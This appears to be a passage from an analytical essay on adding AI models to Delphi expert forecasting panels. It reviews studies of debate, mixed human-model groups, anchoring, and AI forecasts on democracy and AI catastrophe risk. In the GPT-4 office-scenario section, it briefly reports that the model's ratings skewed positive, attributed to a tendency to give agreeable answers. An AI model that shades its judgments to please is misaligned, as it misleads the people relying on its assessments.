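Changing views during a discussion is useful only if people who are wrong change theirs more than people who are right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates instead of a Delphi. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, one true and the other false. A judge, either a person without expertise in the subject or an AI model less capable than the debaters, chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

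Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Their accuracy didn't improve when they heard from a single adviser arguing for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among the models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain the fall.

The contrast in the title is partly due to different starting accuracy. The people began below 50%, and the researchers had chosen the subjects and balanced the judges' prior beliefs so that about half would start out misinformed. These two models began at about 85%, so they had much less to correct. Even after the debate, the human judges were far less accurate than the models had been before it. The study shows that people can learn from hearing a debate, which is a good reason to give Delphi panellists arguments from both sides, but it doesn't show that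 people are better judges than models.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three to seven judges discuss their answers, which produced the finding that matters most for a simulated Delphi. When all the judges ran on the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident at the start. With a mixture of models, the pattern reversed.

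A panel of copies can therefore drive out its one correct member, as happened to the Opus 4.1 persona that read the ransom question correctly.

### Panels of humans and models together

Models that resemble one another may still be useful to people. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) had 18 models judge whether headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, a task people had done in an earlier study. For example, "men more likely than women" became "women more likely than men". The average person judged 55% of the headlines correctly and the average model 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

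Abels and Lenaerts measured how similar two judges' mistakes were. Their statistic is 1 when both judges are right and wrong on exactly the same headlines and 0 when their mistakes are unrelated. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39. The researchers then formed groups of eight, made up of people, models or both. The table shows each group's accuracy when every member counted equally and when an algorithm learned from past answers how much weight to give each member on each kind of headline.

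| Group of eight | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and the best models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

The proposed mechanism is that models contribute accuracy and people contribute variety, so replacing some models with people gives the group some members who are right when all the models are wrong.

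A Delphi gives its members equal weight, and with equal weights, people and randomly chosen models together did worse than the models alone. The mixed group did better only when the organisers had chosen strong models or had learned the weights. Choosing strong models is easy, since general test scores are public, but learning weights requires a record of past answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) combined 15 models' forecasts on prediction-market questions. A weighted combination learned from 160 resolved questions beat every individual model and every simple average on 94 later questions, but nobody has 160 resolved questions about AI catastrophe.

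In the headline experiment, mistakes were more alike in the mixed groups than among people alone. Their average similarity was 0.55 in the mixed groups and 0.39 among people. The models improved the human groups by being more accurate, while adding people made the model groups more varied. Judging whether a headline is real is also very different from forecasting, and the human participants were not specialists. Their mistakes probably vary more than those of specialists who read the same reports.

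A model can widen or narrow the range of views on an expert panel, depending on how far its answer is from the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of some harm at 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20%, and five models all say between 4% and 6%. The models' range is much narrower, but adding one model, at 5%, to the experts raises the standard deviation of the panel's answers from 3.7 points to 5.0. If the models had learned the experts' view and all said 15%, adding one would lower it to 3.4. So models can agree closely with one another and still widen a human panel if they disagree enough with the people on it. The wider panel is more accurate only if the true chance is on the models' side of the experts' average.

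*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* finds that people's and models' errors are positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. On questions like AI catastrophe, where organisers know only that the model's answers have some relation to the truth, they can be sure that adding the model helps only if the correlation is small compared with the model's skill and the noise in the human forecasts.

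### Showing people the model's answer

A Delphi that includes a model would normally show the model's answer to the experts between rounds. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) tested the reverse, showing models the median human forecast. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing it. But averaging the models' original forecasts with the human ones was more accurate still, which fits the loss that Tiwari and colleagues found when models saw an existing forecast first.

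*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found no consistent evidence that AI assistants reduce the variety of people's forecasts. In the experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available throughout. Some had an assistant that gave careful advice, and others had one that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. Even the overconfident assistant helped, which suggests that much of the gain came from having something to argue with.

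These participants had little to lose, since most people are not skilled forecasters. Spiro studied a more skilled crowd, comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved slightly towards what language models would say, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its "after" forecasts start in February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT. Spiro also reports that the variance of the community's forecasts didn't change, but this is the variance across questions, which wouldn't reveal whether individual forecasters had moved closer to one another.

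The effect on a panel could be large without anyone noticing. If 20 experts see a model's answer and each moves a third of the way towards it, the standard deviation of their answers falls by a third. The model then has a third of the weight in the average, as if ten copies of it had joined the 20 experts. If the organisers also count the model as the 21st panellist, its weight rises to 37%, although the report would list it as one of 21 panellists.

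If organisers collect everyone's answers before showing anybody the model's, they can give the model any weight they like in the average. They can't do this if the experts see the model's answer first. Nobody seems to have measured how much seeing a model's answer shifts experts' forecasts in a Delphi on AI risk. Organisers could test this with a small change to the second round, by showing the model's answer and reasons to a random half of the experts and comparing how far each half moves and how much its spread shrinks.

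## Panels that have put AI answers beside experts' answers

Few organisers have let an AI answer change the figure they report, but several have put AI answers next to experts' answers to the same questions. How much they learned depended on which systems they asked, when they asked, and whether anyone had to give reasons for their answers.

### Political scientists and three AI systems

The largest comparison is in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a project that tracks the health of American democracy. The project surveyed 568 political scientists between 10 and 27 July 2026. Six of the questions came from a Metaculus tournament, with the same fine print, and asked about events such as the government charging a journalist under the Espionage Act. The project reported separate forecasts from the experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen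 and FutureSearch). Each AI system had reached the top ten of a Metaculus tournament with more than 500 entrants.

The project first adjusted the experts' forecasts, because in past surveys they had expected more bad events than happened. It fitted a curve to the old forecasts and outcomes, showing how often events with a given expert median came true. If events with a median of 40% had happened 20% of the time, a new median of 40% would become 20%. The project did not adjust the AI forecasts this way.

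This method needs a record of resolved questions. Bright Line Watch had no such record for its conditional questions, such as how likely a refusal to concede is to overturn an election result, so it left those answers unadjusted and warned that they were probably too high. An AI-risk panel also lacks this record for every question about catastrophe.

The groups mostly agreed on the six questions. All of them gave low odds to a suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–2028 (4–11%) and roughly even odds to an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician (46–61%). The AI systems and the adjusted experts gave 11–24% odds that the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order, but the Metaculus community gave 45%.

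The AI systems gave higher forecasts than the experts and the Metaculus community on whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The adjusted expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus community's was 17%. Preseen gave 26%, FutureSearch 37% and Mantic 42%.

Another forecast was of the experts' own rating of American democracy, which was 60 out of 100 in July. Metaculus forecasters expected it to fall to 51 by the end of the year, which would be the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56, within the range of 54 to 60 that the experts had given since September 2025. The project does not seem to have published a year-end rating yet.

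### The concession forecasts after the election

The midterms are over, but the concession question stays open until the end of December. Metaculus' page *3 senate or governor races hold no debates in these years* also lists the concession question and shows that it resolved as "no" for both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024.

Republican Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who might have refused to concede, accepted defeat in late November, a day after the state certified the count (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Doug Jones would not concede the Alabama governor's race on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*), but he may have conceded later, and the race may not count as competitive.

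Press reports conflict on how often losing candidates concede. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quotes *Wired* as reporting that election deniers seemed to be accepting defeat. A week later, the same site's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the *New York Times* as suggesting that refusals to concede might be more common than ever.

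If the question resolves as "no", the adjusted experts will get a Brier score of 0.02, the Metaculus community 0.03 and the median AI system 0.14. If it resolves as "yes", the scores will be 0.74, 0.69 and 0.40. Either way, a single question is weak evidence of who is better at forecasting threats to democracy.

### Evidence that the crowd had missed

The AI systems were more useful on questions where the event had already happened. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. The Metaculus community put the probability at 7%, Preseen at 100% and FutureSearch at 99%. Both systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former chief of the Navy Reserve, had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. That met the question's detailed criteria, and Metaculus resolved it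 as "yes".

Another question asked whether a government department would award a firm a benefit worth $100 million after the firm spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. The community put the chance at 13%, while FutureSearch put it at 92%, citing a Department of Homeland Security contract with GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a political group that supports Trump. Metaculus resolved that question as "yes" too. It also annulled a question about mergers after Preseen and FutureSearch cited cases that showed the criteria were faulty.

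On four other questions, one or both of those systems gave a high probability because of past events, but Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was enough to resolve them. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the Metaculus community gave 3%.

An organiser could not have distinguished the 99% forecast about Lacore from the 98% forecast about the state law by the numbers alone. The written reasons made this possible because a person could look up the candidate and the contract. Mantic gave the Lacore question 24% and did not mention her in its reasons, so an organiser who asked only Mantic would have missed the evidence.

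These disputes about past events explain much of the disagreement between the crowd and the AI systems. The correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, which had not yet begun. For the 2027–2028 questions about events that had not already occurred in 2025–2026, it was 0.65. Metaculus forecasts are public, and Bright Line Watch does not say whether the AI systems used them, so some of the agreement could come from the systems copying the crowd.

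The AI systems also differed from one another. FutureSearch's average forecast for 2027–2028 was 42%, against 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen.

### Four models on AI catastrophe

The closest comparison to an AI-risk panel is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the organisers of LEAP launched in September 2026. It shows forecasts by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The dashboard updates weekly, and each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale with its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

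The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' median with the LEAP experts' answers to a similar question a few months earlier. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population.

| By the end of | Four models (September 2026) | LEAP experts (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
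| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' median forecast was higher than the experts' at every date, but the models disagreed with each other. For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four was 6%, which is the average of the middle two, so both of those must have been at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, while Opus 5 was slightly below the experts. The choice of model affected the forecast more than the choice between models and experts.

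AIRO picks the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with a limit of one per model family. At launch, two of the four were still from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so a bias common to those two companies would not show up as disagreement among the four.

It is hard to say whether the gap between the models' median of 6% and the experts' 2% contains independent information. The models searched the web after the LEAP results came out, but the gap shows that they were not simply copying the experts' figure. They could also have read much higher estimates. The institute's own announcement mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%.

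### GPT-4 and the office of the future

In *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) tried to get GPT-4 to imitate an expert panel. The panel came from a 2021 Delphi study in which 20 experts, including architects, trend researchers and science fiction authors, rated 23 scenarios about office work, such as people holding team meetings in self-driving cars on the way to work. In 2023, GPT-4 rated the same scenarios in 20 roles based on the experts' fields, on a scale from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely).

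GPT-4's and the experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 and the same sign for 18 of the 23 scenarios. GPT-4's ratings were more positive, averaging 0.58 against the experts' 0.32. It used "very unlikely" once in 420 ratings, whereas the experts used it 41 times. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to give agreeable answers. That is plausible, but the scenarios are set 10 to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to know which group was too positive.

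GPT-4's average ratings were also further from zero than the experts', at 0.93 against 0.45. This is probably because the GPT-4 roles agreed more, not because they were more confident. The standard deviation of the ratings for a scenario averaged 0.47 among the GPT-4 roles and 1.13 among the experts. When experts disagree, their ratings cancel out and the average ends up near zero, but the GPT-4 roles rarely disagreed enough for that to happen.

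The researchers then tried to bring the model closer to the experts. Adding detail about the study to the prompt lowered the correlation to 0.45, although with 23 scenarios the drop could be due to chance. They also gave GPT-4 each expert's name, job and experience and told it to draw on anything that person had published. The correlation between an expert's ratings and those of their imitation was 0.11. This is a harder test than the Brazilian study's, which asked the people imitated to approve the answers.

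Mueller and colleagues conclude that the moderate agreement makes GPT-4 a reliable extra perspective, but agreement cannot show that a perspective is new. Better evidence of novelty comes from the 30 variations GPT-4 wrote on ten of the scenarios. Two of the researchers independently rated eight of the variations as innovative.

### Gemini as a preparer of evidence

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to draft the questionnaires, summarised published research and answered the questions itself. Panels of six senior experts also answered the questions. A human facilitator chose which sources Gemini could use and checked its material before the experts saw it.

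The researchers first tested whether Gemini could reproduce six published statements of expert consensus, on insomnia, concussion, high blood pressure, back pain, shoulder pain and sedentary behaviour. They told it to use only public evidence from before each statement. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%) in their results section but 84% of 32 in their discussion, and don't explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, Gemini had probably learned from some of the statements in training, since they date from 2012 to 2024 and the model from 2025. Telling it to ignore later sources cannot undo that.

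Six sleep specialists and Gemini then answered the same 20 questions about insomnia, with neither side seeing the other's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority of specialists on 19. The exception was a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed because of short-term trials, while the specialists were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data. The questions came from one of the published statements, so if most of them were recommendations that specialists had already endorsed, a panellist who agreed with everything would also have done well.

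The specialists gave a wider range of reasons than Gemini, using all seven of the kinds that Speed and Metwally identified. Gemini cited research, general principles and conditions such as the type of patient, but never practical constraints, the stage of treatment or its own experience. It has no patients, so it would have had to invent any reason from experience. For an AI-risk panel, the equivalent would be a malware analyst's knowledge of how long criminals take to adopt a new tool, which she has learned by watching them and may never have written down.

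Two further studies compared Gemini with senior experts on endurance and strength training. Gemini disagreed with the experts on only four of 159 strength questions. On the endurance questions, it chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than they did.

Speed and Metwally say that Gemini helped the panels cover the subject faster, but they ran no panel without Gemini for comparison. Their claim that six experts are enough depends on the facilitator, who classified the experts' reasons and judged when a new expert added nothing. The facilitator could also declare a "conditional consensus" when experts' ratings varied but their reasons seemed compatible, and 94 of the 159 strength questions were classified this way. That may suit training advice, but on AI risk it would hide how much the experts disagreed. Google funded the study and employs both researchers.

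### The choices an organiser has to make

The four cases handled the AI answers in different ways.

| Study | AI panellists | When they answered | Who gave written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch | Three forecasting systems | Between 24 days before the expert survey opened and its last day | AI systems only |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four models from two companies | Three to four months after the experts | Both |
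| Mueller and colleagues | One model in 20 roles | About two years after the experts | Both, though the experts did so about a quarter of the time |
| Speed and Metwally | One model | At about the same time, in the insomnia study | Both |

None of these panels counted the AI answers in the experts' result. With a large panel, counting them would have made little difference. If all 568 political scientists had put the concession question at 14%, adding the three AI systems as ordinary members would have raised the mean to 14.1%. Readers could notice the AI forecasts only because they were reported separately. One AI answer added to a panel of six experts would have a seventh of the weight, so the organisers would need a good reason to give it that much.

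The order of the answers matters because a forecaster who answers later has more news and may have seen the earlier answers. Bright Line Watch dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus forecasts to 11 August, so eight weeks of events could explain some of the gap between them. The AIRO models answered after LEAP had published its results. A cleaner comparison would collect all the answers in the same week, before anyone publishes results.

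The Lacore case suggests that, between rounds, the organisers could give the experts the evidence a model found, with the source, but withhold the model's probability. The experts would then learn what they had missed without being drawn towards the model's estimate.

Someone also has to be accountable for a model's reasons. An organiser can phone an expert and ask what they meant. Bright Line Watch published the AI systems' rationales as supplied, averaging 220 words for Mantic and 1,513 for Preseen, and one of FutureSearch's rationales showed that the system had not assumed the event the question told it to assume. The experts may have made the same mistake, but nobody can check because the survey was too long to ask them for reasons. In the Gemini studies, the facilitator was responsible for the model's material, which makes responsibility clearer but gives one person a lot of power over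 the result. Sharing that work among two or three panellists, each checking the sources behind some of the model's claims, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Experts who use a chatbot themselves

Even if an organiser excludes AI panellists, experts may ask a chatbot for help with their answers. There seems to be no published measure of how many do. Mueller and colleagues' human panel answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it avoids this problem. Speed and Metwally asked each participant for a written justification of every rating, with 159 ratings in the strength study alone, but their methods section describes no check on whether a chatbot wrote any of the justifications.

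Looking up research with a chatbot is much like using a search engine, but it harms the panel's forecast when several experts take their numbers from the same model. Suppose a panel has 20 experts whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another, as in the earlier example, and a model is as accurate as any of them and equally correlated with them. If all 20 answer for themselves, the variance of their average is 0.335. If five of them submit the model's number, it rises to 0.370, though the report would still list 20 human experts. Leaving those five out would give 0.347, so the panel would be more accurate without them.

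The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether its writer used a chatbot. GPT-4's comments in the office study averaged 35 words and the experts' averaged 12, but conscientious experts also write long comments. Vague comments are weak evidence too, since over half of the answers from the less experienced participants in the strength study were vague, with phrases such as "depends on the person".

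Organisers could put their questions to the most popular chatbots before the survey opens, then check whether an unusual number of experts give exactly the chatbots' figures. This would catch only crude copying, and it would produce false alarms when chatbots and experts both repeat a familiar number such as 10%.

Asking experts whether they used AI is probably more useful. Mueller and colleagues recommend telling human panellists which ratings come from AI, but neither they, Speed and Metwally, nor Bright Line Watch describe a rule requiring experts to disclose their own use of it. In every round, a panel could ask each expert whether they used a model to find sources, write their reasons or choose their number, and which model they used. People are more likely to admit to this when their answers are anonymous, as they are in a Delphi. The organisers could then publish the average with and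 without the experts who used a model to choose their number.
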